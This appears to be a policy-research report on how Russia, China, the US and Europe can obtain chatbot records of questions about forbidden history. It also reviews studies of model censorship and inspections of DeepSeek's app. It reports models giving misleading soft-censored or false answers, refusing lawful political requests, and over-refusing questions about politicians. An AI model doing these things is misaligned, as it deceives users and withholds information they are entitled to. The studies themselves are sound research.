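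The text of the law allows no defence of curiosity, scholarship or loyalty to the state. Early in 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development proposed to exempt searches for scientific purposes and law enforcement, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Ministry of Digital Development proposes exemption*. The ministry attached the change to a package of anti-fraud bills, which became law on 26 June 2026 after substantial changes to its text, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Anti-Fraud 2.0*. That September, *Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offenses of the Russian Federation* (2026), a paper in a Russian law journal, still treated the boundary between unlawful search and legitimate research as a problem. The paper mainly discusses how to count offences. Article 13.53 provides no way to tell whether someone who opens five listed texts in an evening has committed one violation or five,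 and a long chat with a chatbot would raise the same problem.

The fine is small, and courts have already imposed it, first on a man who had googled a Ukrainian brigade (The Moscow Times, 2025). Other consequences can be worse. ADVANT Beiten warns that the authorities may confiscate the phone or computer and so gain access to everything else on it, and that a foreigner with two administrative offences in three years may lose the right to enter Russia.

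The article also makes records more useful to investigators. Meduza explains that the police can draw up a report only if they find the evidence themselves, for example in the browser history of a phone they are holding. A chatbot's visible history would be equally good evidence. The FSB, the security service, can collect evidence remotely from online services that have to give it access.

### What Russia requires of online services

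The law classifies those services as "organisers of the dissemination of information". Article 10.1 of the federal law on information, No. 149-FZ, applies to anyone who runs a system for receiving, transmitting, delivering or processing electronic messages between internet users. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, keeps the register of these organisers, which includes the social network VK and many services of Yandex, Russia's largest search company.

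A registered service must store its users' messages inside Russia for up to six months. Since January 2026 it has had to keep metadata for three years, up from one year under the original rule. It must give this material to the security agencies, install equipment that gives them direct access to it, and hand over whatever they need to decode encrypted messages. The equipment is known as SORM, from the Russian for "system for operational-search measures".

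Lawmakers designed these rules for messengers and email. They may also apply to chatbots, depending on whether a conversation between a person and a program counts as an exchange of messages between users. The word "processing" would help the regulator argue that it does, and Yandex would be in a weak position to object because its other services are already on the register. GigaChat's state-controlled owner is even less likely to resist. A Russian user of either company's chatbot would be wise to assume that the FSB can get the log, though Article 10.1 does not explicitly settle the matter.

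By law, the FSB needs a court order to read communications, but the European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that the security services did not have to show the order to the company. With direct access through SORM, they could technically intercept communications without one. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that the storage and decryption duties in Article 10.1 violated the right to private life. Telegram, the messenger in that case, had been fined for refusing to help decode the messages of six users. Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time of the ruling, which changed nothing in practice.

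### What China requires of chatbot providers

China has several layers of rules, and some fit chatbots better than others. The general one is the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective January 2026, and renumbered its articles, which makes older commentary confusing. The article numbers below follow CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text.

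Article 26 requires companies to check the real identity of people who sign up for internet access, a phone line, instant messaging or a service for publishing information. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about 74,000 dollars, and may lose its licence. A chatbot does not clearly fall into any of these categories, but that hardly matters inside mainland China, where the user's phone number is already linked to an identity card.

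Article 23 requires logs to be kept for at least six months. It covers records of how the network is running and of security incidents, which clearly include login times and internet addresses but may not include the words of a conversation. Commentators sometimes read the article as requiring every chat to be kept for six months. However, a provider that kept only technical records for that long and deleted the chats sooner could reasonably argue that it had complied with this article.

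Article 49 requires a company that discovers its users have published banned information to stop its spread, delete it, keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. A prompt is not published, so this duty, too, is hard to apply to a chatbot. Article 30 is broader. It requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and the state security agencies when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes, and it has no exception for private conversations.

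In 2023, seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which mostly close the gaps left by the general law. The measures apply to any service that generates text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Two of the articles have opposing effects.

Article 11 requires providers to keep users' prompts and usage records confidential. Providers must not collect personal information they do not need, unlawfully store prompts or records that could identify the user, or unlawfully give users' prompts or records to others. Users can ask to see, correct or delete their personal information.

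Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through the service must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the responsible authority. Providers must ordinarily store little, but Article 11 only prohibits keeping records "unlawfully", so it does not stop them from keeping the records on suspected offenders that Article 14 requires.

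The Measures do not define illegal activity, so it is unclear how this applies to a history question. Asking how many people died in Beijing in 1989 is not in itself a listed offence, but trying to make the chatbot write a leaflet about those deaths for distribution might count as incitement. A compliance officer who is unsure has an incentive to report, since the company may be punished for failing to report but is unlikely to suffer for reporting too much.

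Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) also points to 2020 rules on the "ecosystem" of online content, which require filtering. Article 6 of those rules repeats the ban on denying the deeds of heroes and martyrs, so a memory law written for publishers also shapes chatbot filters. The 2025 national safety standard turns the bans into 31 named risks that providers can test for. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to get the official approval that a public chatbot needs.

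### The dispute over the National Intelligence Law

Western warnings about Chinese apps usually cite a different statute, the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to call on them for help. Article 16, as quoted in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, lets officers question people and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items".

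Many people read China's National Intelligence Law as requiring Chinese companies to give the state any data it asks for. *China's National Intelligence Law*, a page on the anonymous website Are We Screwed, describes "no public court process and no right to refuse". The American government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) makes a more careful but still broad claim that China's data, espionage and intelligence laws together expand the legal grounds for accessing data held by American firms in China.

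The law's scope gives good support to this reading. Lawfare points out that Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which extends to politics, society and culture. A state that regards the memory of 1989 as a threat to the regime could easily treat questions about it as a matter of national security.

China law scholars have replied that the text gives the agencies less power than this. They argue that the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits Article 7, and that Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Article 7 on its own reads like a general declaration of civic duty, which is common in Chinese statutes, and it sets out no procedure. Article 16 requires officers to obtain approval and show identification. Whether Article 14 lets the agencies order help depends partly on the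 translation. In the Canadian publication they "request" help, while in the China Justice Observer, a Chinese legal website, they "may require" it. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either. *China-National Intelligence Law*, an article reposted by CCAS, adds that the drafters softened some of the duties between the May 2017 draft and the final version, though it still describes the remaining ones as serious and open-ended.

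The same scholars do not conclude that user data is safe. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that people had misread the law, but that its wording hardly matters for judging the risk. In 2019, Donald Clarke of George Washington University criticised a legal opinion that Huawei, the telecoms company, had submitted to American regulators to show that Chinese law did not oblige it to plant spying devices in its equipment. Clarke objected that a company in China has no independent court to protect it if officials ask for something the law does not authorise.

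This seems the better account, because a company that depends on the state for its licence, its bank loans and its founders' freedom to travel will find it hard to refuse to help on the ground that Article 7 of the intelligence law is merely declaratory. The argument over Article 7 also draws attention away from more ordinary police powers. An officer investigating a user in Wuhan would not need the intelligence law. Article 54 of the Criminal Procedure Law already lets the police collect evidence from any organisation, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges the company to help, in both cases without a judge's approval.

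### How American powers compare

American law also compels companies to hand over chats, so it is more useful to compare countries by their safeguards: whether someone independent has to approve the demand, whether the user finds out, and whether the company can refuse and have its objections heard.

American police normally need a search warrant under the Stored Communications Act to get the content of stored communications. To obtain one, they must show a judge probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime. Lawyers still disagree about how this 1986 law applies to chatbots, since the user is talking to the company's own machine, not another person. The government does not have to tell the user about a warrant. The company may tell the user unless a judge has forbidden it, and it can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand.

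Metadata has weaker protection than the content of conversations. Investigators can obtain a subscriber's name, payment details, session times and internet addresses with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. In national security cases, the FBI can demand a narrower set of records by issuing its own letter, usually with a gag order. An agency that already knows what someone asked, from a leak or a screenshot, may therefore need only a subpoena or a letter to learn who asked it.

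Foreign intelligence orders differ most from a warrant. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renewed in 2024 until April 2026, the government can order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's general rules each year, but not each target. People learn of the surveillance only if the government uses the material against them in a legal proceeding. A company can contest an order in the same court, where hearings are secret. Yahoo did so in 2008, under an earlier law, and lost. A historian in Warsaw who uses ChatGPT has much less protection against this power than one in Chicago, although the government must be seeking foreign intelligence, which a question about 1939 is unlikely to contain.

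| Demand | Independent approval | Notice to the user | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police or state security | Approval inside the agency; no judge | Required of state bodies in principle, but not where it would hinder their work | No court challenge to demands in a criminal investigation |
| Russian FSB, registered service | Court order on paper, which the company need not see | None | Refusal brings fines or blocking; direct access leaves nothing to refuse |
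| American search warrant | Judge, for each case | Company may tell the user unless a judge forbids it | Challenge in court |
| American Section 702 directive | Court, for the programme's rules only | Only if used against the person in a proceeding | Challenge in a secret court |

The warrant requirement does comparatively well in this table, but part of its value comes from America's lack of memory laws. Asking about a massacre is not a crime in America, so no judge there can find probable cause on that basis. A warrant requirement would protect the person asking much less in a country where the question was an offence. America's lack of memory laws also helps foreign users of American services. A Russian prosecutor who wanted the text of a ChatGPT conversation would ordinarily have to apply through the American Justice Department, and an American judge would have to approve a warrant.

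### Why Europe's transfer rules miss direct collection

Chapter V of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data to countries without comparable protection. The exporter must usually sign standard contract terms with the recipient and assess whether the foreign state's surveillance powers would prevent the recipient from honoring them. If so, and no extra measure solves the problem, the data must stay in Europe.

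Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros under these rules in May 2025. TikTok had given staff in China remote access to European users' data without showing that the data would remain adequately protected under Chinese law. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law among the problems. TikTok contested the decision.

Chapter V probably doesn't apply to DeepSeek's app, even though the company keeps the data in China, because users send their questions straight to the company. Christakis explains the test for the IAPP, using guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators. A transfer happens only when an exporter subject to the GDPR sends data to a separate organisation outside the EU. A pupil in Lyon who uses the app, a situation almost the same as the guidelines' first example, is not an exporter,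 because the pupil is not a company processing other people's data.

If the pupil's school built a homework helper on DeepSeek's API, the school would be a data exporter and would have to assess Chinese surveillance law before sending any questions. No such assessment is required when the pupil asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen directly, even though the question ends up on the same kind of server in China. The cases differ because the rule was meant to stop European companies from moving data out of the law's reach, and a foreign company that serves Europeans directly is supposed to be within that reach already.

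Several regulators nevertheless described DeepSeek's practice as a transfer. Berlin's data protection commissioner did so in June 2025 and asked Apple and Google to treat the app as illegal content. Both companies declined to remove it. Christakis does not dispute the concern about access by Chinese authorities but thinks relying on the wrong legal basis makes enforcement easier to challenge.

DeepSeek still needs a lawful ground for using the data, and it must explain how it uses the data, answer users' requests and keep the data secure. The security duty, in Article 32, is the most promising of these for someone worried about the Chinese state. But it doesn't specifically address foreign police, and a regulator would have to argue that lawful access under Chinese law is a security failure. DeepSeek also had to appoint a representative in the EU, but did so only in late May 2025, after it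 had initially claimed that European law did not apply to it and after the Greek authority had taken action.

A year of enforcement achieved little else. Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours of taking up the case, and the ban was still in force a year later. Investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions. According to Christakis, the company had still not offered to store European users' data in Europe or explained what access Chinese authorities might have to it.

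### Powers on paper and powers in use

None of these texts shows that an official has ever read a chatbot log because of a question about history. Article 14 of China's 2023 Measures, for example, does not require anyone to publish how many reports providers make or what the reported users asked.

A state may also do more than its laws allow. Russian law required a court order, but SORM let the security services work around that requirement, and Clarke argues that officials can obtain things from Chinese companies that no statute entitles them to. Someone who relies on the text of the laws can therefore overestimate what one state does and underestimate what another does. Article 13.53 is unusual in that its text can already be compared with actual fines, which were for using browsers and search engines.

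## Tests of how models answer forbidden historical questions

Chinese law requires chatbot providers to filter what their services produce, and anyone with an account can see some of the effects by asking questions. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of answers, mostly about current politics and less often about history. These answers are good evidence of which subjects a service avoids, but much weaker evidence of what the company does with the questions afterwards.

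In hard censorship, the chatbot refuses to answer, returns an error or gives a stock reply. In soft censorship, it answers but leaves out or plays down key facts. If someone asks how many people died in Beijing in June 1989, "Let's talk about something else" is hard censorship, and a paragraph on the restoration of order that mentions no deaths is soft censorship. Soft censorship is more difficult to measure because researchers first have to decide what a full answer would contain.

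### Chinese models

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested R1, the open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. They drew up a list of 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030. The filtering was needed to exclude requests that any cautious model might refuse. An earlier public collection of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics consisted largely of such requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them.

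The set of 10,030 prompts includes only those that R1 censored, so it doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers asked the model 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics. On the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to China's famine, it censored 20 of the 30, one of the lowest rates. This may be because the Communist Party admitted partial blame in 1981, so an answer can criticize the campaign and still follow the official position.

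R1 seldom refused outright. In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases it gave a template-like answer favourable to China, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step in these cases. When DeepSeek's models do show their reasoning, researchers can use it to measure soft censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to study what the final answer leaves out.

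*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, including events that censors had removed from social media and people whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked, and repeated each one 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The American models refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

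The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. Pan and Xu still caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

A newer test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), asked 19 models to write social media posts promoting 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. It also asked for posts promoting 50 uncontroversial political claims. Each claim came in four wordings, all in English. The table gives the share of responses that kept the claim intact or made it stronger.

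| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2's developer, Z.ai, forbids users to harm any country's national interests, yet the model wrote these posts almost as readily as any others. A model from a Chinese developer is therefore not necessarily censored, at least when a user writes in English and reaches it through an outside service, as these testers did. The scores cover all 50 claims, including some about Taiwan and Xinjiang, so they do not measure history alone. Writing a post is also closer than asking a question to what memory laws punish.

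In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign country. They refused 60% of requests for help organising people and 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. They also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

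This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could bring people together more readily than posts that criticised the government. If the same pattern holds for history, models should refuse questions about the dead of 1989 less often than requests for help planning a vigil for them, but Liu and colleagues tested no historical subjects. The models still refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

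The language of the question changes the result, though not always in the same direction. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, found that DeepSeek's chat model passed five out of ten questions on Taiwan's status in Chinese but only one in English, though ten questions are too few to settle much. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, but only 2% in English, so an English-language audit that counts refusals can miss much of this deflection.

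### Russian models

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested 14 models, including two Russian ones, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. They used the prompt "tell me about" to ask each model about 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, and collected 156,486 answers. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but the two Russian models refused very often in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. This suggests that their developers had a domestic audience in mind.

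Both models often gave the same prewritten reply to different questions. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT answered that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. A user who follows such a link leaves a second record with Yandex.

The test used models from 2024 and covered people instead of events, so it is only indirect evidence of how GigaChat would now answer a question about the Soviet invasion of Poland. A refusal is also not necessarily political, since some replies stated only that the model did not know the person.

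To measure soft censorship, the researchers identified crimes, human rights abuses and achievements that at least 80% of the models mentioned, and counted an omission when a model left one out. They give the example of an answer about Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. YandexGPT had one of the higher omission rates. Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. Most of the models used to set the standard were Western, however, which may exaggerate the omissions of the others. The models reached the 80% threshold on crimes for only 9 of the 57 people born in China.

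### What Western models leave out

Claude also had a high omission rate in that test, perhaps partly because its answers were shorter than most. For 9% of the relevant figures from developed countries outside the United States, GPT-4o left out a crime that most models mentioned. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more often than any other Western model, and most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google probably wanted to keep Gemini out of domestic political arguments, but the refusals also leave students who want a politician's biography without an answer.

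Western models are also more cautious about China than about other countries. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the American models refused 23% of requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September 2025 and lists "suffering under communist rule in China" among the topics that DeepSeek refused. An emulated version of ChatGPT refused it too. Such questions contain a lot of violence, which may trigger an ordinary safety filter without any political instruction.

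Some of the bias comes from the training text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) compared answers to the same questions in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found signs in all seven Western models that the Simplified answers were blander or closer to censored text. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* identified more than three million documents from Chinese state-coordinated media in one widely used training collection. Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

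An American chatbot may give a user in Taipei and a user in Shanghai different accounts of the same event, even though nobody has censored either answer, because the model learned from text that left something out. This kind of omission adds no risk from records, since the service can produce it without identifying the question as sensitive.

### In the model or around it

A developer can deliberately censor a model by training it to refuse questions or recite the official position. This behaviour is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them also copies the censorship. A provider can instead use a separate filter on the questions or answers, which stays on its servers when the model is copied.

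Researchers can test whether refusals come from the provider's filter or the model by running the same weights somewhere else. If the refusals disappear, the filter caused them, and if they remain, they probably come from the model. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted in copies people ran themselves. They also used Microsoft's Azure service to put their 10,030 prompts to an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The model gave a stock pro-China answer to 12.9% of them and refused another 0.5%, mostly questions about Tiananmen. Microsoft can apply its own filters, but they would be unlikely to add praise for China, so most of these responses must come from the weights.

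DeepSeek's own app was running V3 when Ablove and colleagues saw its filter block the Tiananmen question. DeepSeek apparently used both methods on that subject. The two teams asked different questions, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give the filter's exact share. A cleaner experiment would ask the app and an independent copy of the same model the same questions on the same day.

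Censorship in a model's weights does not always survive further training. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing ones from Alibaba and Meta on R1's output, and these censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. That probably explains why a small version of R1 on a laptop could answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre. But *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models kept official Chinese positions after Japanese companies had retrained them. Very little training data is needed to introduce censorship. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

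Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with that of Meta's Llama and isolated a pattern in Qwen that they labelled "CCP alignment". They could increase or reduce Qwen's censorship on sensitive Chinese topics by strengthening or weakening this pattern. They also found a pattern for American exceptionalism in Llama.

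When a model's weights are not public, the form of a refusal is the best clue to whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and word-for-word identical replies as signs of a filter, because a model that composes its own refusals tends to vary them. When Kimi K3 was given the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench*, its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of them with an error code for filtered content. The model complied with about a quarter of the 200, so it must have declined or softened the claim by itself in roughly half.

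How consistently a service blocks a prompt is another clue to how it filters. Ablove and colleagues put 80 questions to five Chinese services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the resulting 240 prompts five times. Baidu's service blocked 186 of them at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Filters on the prompt gave almost the same result every time. Filters on the answer were erratic because the model words its answer differently each time, and only 29 of the 349 prompts they caught were blocked in all five runs. Every question that the prompt filters blocked contained a word or combination of words that was enough to trigger the filter on its own.

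### From a blocked question to a record

To block forbidden questions, a filter must first distinguish them from permitted ones. The provider's server therefore holds the result of that check, at least briefly, and the provider can turn it into a flag. Network traffic supports this inference. DeepSeek's server gave "content_filter" as its reason for stopping, and Baidu's sent fields named "antiFlag" and "isSafe" to the browser. A leaked Chinese dataset for training a model to detect sensitive text also suggests that this kind of sorting is routine.

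The next steps, storing the verdict and linking it to a person, would be easy but are unproven. Storing it would take one more database column, and linking it would take no extra work if the prompt came from a logged-in account. Chinese providers also have a reason to do both, because the national standard calls for suspending users who repeatedly enter forbidden input. But a user can see the same error message whether the company deletes the verdict within a second or forwards it to the police.

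A service may also flag a question that it answers without censorship. Qwen's topic tags show that its service was classifying questions without blocking them. A provider that wanted to know who asks about 1989 would do better to answer, since refusing would warn the user to stop.

Censorship trained into a model's weights doesn't require a separate decision about each prompt, but on DeepSeek's own service the log would still contain the model's stock answer, and anyone with access could later search for its phrases. Models can also label prompts when asked to. Liu and colleagues had Chinese models classify political requests they had been refusing, and three of the four distinguished plain criticism from organising 95% of the time.

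Outsiders could test whether a service stores flags by opening two new accounts. They would enter forbidden historical questions in one and harmless questions in the other, then ask both the same neutral questions for several weeks. If the service restricted only the first account, or demanded new proof of identity from it, the company would almost certainly have stored flags. The testers could also request a copy of the personal data held on each account, as European and Chinese rules allow. A flag in the copy would confirm that the service stores them, but the company may not disclose everything, so the absence of a flag would prove little. A leaked database with verdicts next to user numbers would be stronger evidence.

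None of this would show that a company had passed a flag to the state. Showing that would require an official request, a police or court file that cites the flag, or testimony from an employee who handled the transfer.

### DeepSeek's questions to Claude

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In some of them, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic said the purpose was "likely" to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

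If that is right, DeepSeek was working to replace blunt refusals with smooth evasions, and tests that count refusals will increasingly underestimate its censorship. But Anthropic inferred this purpose, and it did not publish the prompts, say how many concerned politics, or mention history. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes DeepSeek's total as quite small. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and used the episode to argue for export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes a sceptical reaction online.

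Anthropic examined the content of politically sensitive prompts and used the metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, which shows what an American provider can do with its records. It did this to enforce its own terms, and says it is sharing technical indicators from the three campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". Its accusation contains no evidence that DeepSeek flags or reports its own users.

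## Inspections of apps and network traffic

Researchers inspect a chatbot's app or website to find out which companies receive users' questions. Testing the chatbot's answers can't show this, though it can show which questions the chatbot avoids. Researchers focused mostly on DeepSeek after its app reached the top of Apple's download chart in January 2025.

### How an outsider inspects an app

Inspectors install the app on a phone and route the phone's internet traffic through a computer that records it. For each message, the recording shows the size, the time, the destination and whether the app encrypted it. Most apps use TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". Inspectors control the phone, so they can usually make it trust the recording computer and then read the encrypted messages too. A stranger on the same network can't normally do this. Inspectors then look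 up who owns each destination.

Inspectors also take the app apart and search its code for server addresses, encryption keys and tracking tools. The two methods can give different results, because code may contain functions that never run, while a traffic recording covers only what the app did during the test. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports more trackers in the apps' code than in their traffic. It also reports that the apps sent this traffic over encrypted connections.

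### DeepSeek's app and website in early 2025

NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones and published its results on 6 February 2025. When a user first opened the app, it registered the phone with several servers and sent some of the registration data without encryption. Apple's system normally stops apps from sending unencrypted data, but DeepSeek had turned this protection off for the whole app. Anyone who could see the traffic, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, could read the phone's language, its operating system and an identifier that reappeared in later messages.

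The questions themselves appear to have been encrypted in transit, since the address for chat messages in NowSecure's list of servers begins with "https". If someone in a café asked the app how many people died in Beijing in 1989, an observer on the café's network could have seen that they used DeepSeek, but not what they asked. BGR, a technology news site, nevertheless reported that the app sent chats over an unsecured connection. That mistake is easy to make because NowSecure's own summary lists "prompt data" among the things at risk.

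By reading the code, the inspectors also found that the app encrypted a user ID with an outdated method and a key written into the app itself, so anyone who extracted the key could decrypt the ID. They also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone. An attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to do this, but police who seize phones often have that access.

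NowSecure also found that the app recorded metadata such as the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name, and sent device and performance data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. NowSecure's co-founder told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app was "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting", which means combining small details to recognise a particular phone. NowSecure illustrates why this matters with two imagined users who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student, while the other is using an iPad on a network reserved for American emergency services and could interest a spy. Metadata could likewise distinguish a pupil asking about 1989 from an official in Taipei asking the same question.

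NowSecure sells app testing, so it had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but it published server addresses and code that others could check. Its findings apply to the version it tested. By April, DeepSeek had fixed several security flaws that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

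Feroot Security, a Canadian company, examined the website instead. In February 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's login page contained disguised code that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that American regulators had barred from the US market. Other experts confirmed to the Associated Press that the code was there. None of them saw data go to China Mobile during test logins from North America, though they could not rule it out for other users. Chinese websites often let people log in through their phone company, which may explain the code.

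Two months later, a committee of the US House of Representatives claimed that DeepSeek was channelling American users' data to the Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Feroot's inspection does not support this claim, because finding code that could contact a phone company does not show that it did, let alone that the party received anything.

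### What South Korea's regulator found

Unlike these companies, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had the power to question DeepSeek and ask for documents. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country on 15 February 2025. On 24 April, the commission announced that in the month before the suspension, DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or obtaining their consent.

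One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which runs Volcengine, had received the text of users' prompts as well as device and network information. A Korean user's question about Tiananmen could therefore have reached a second company in China, which might have kept its own log that officials could demand. The published findings, as Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily report them, do not mention any official demanding such a log.

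DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers and said that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations, and that nobody would use the data for marketing. The commission answered that none of this required sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count the same person up to 30 times. The number of different people was probably much smaller.

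NowSecure had already seen phones contacting Volcengine, but the data it described concerned devices and performance, not users' questions. The commission learned more partly because DeepSeek gave it documents on the overseas transfers. Traffic recorded on a phone would not show whether DeepSeek's own servers passed prompts on.

The investigation also addressed a concern about keystroke patterns, which can help identify a person by the way they type. An early version of DeepSeek's policy stated that the company collected them. By DeepSeek's own account, it had never done so anywhere and had included the clause prematurely while designing the service. It later removed the clause.

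DeepSeek added a way to opt out of training in March and later published its policy in Korean. The commission also recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent to Volcano. Downloads resumed on 28 April, when DeepSeek had accepted only part of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. Traffic can show that an app has stopped sending data to a company, but not that the company has deleted the data it already had.

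The commission had also spent about five months in 2024 inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. Its head of investigations said that ChatGPT and other services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission.

### The Italian and German cases

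Italy and Germany relied less on technical evidence. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept it. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer inadequate and, on 30 January 2025, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force a year later. The app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

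The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google on 27 June. The Commissioner did not need to record any traffic first, because DeepSeek stated in its policy that it stored data in China. EU law required Apple and Google to review the report promptly but let them decide whether to remove the app, and they kept it available.

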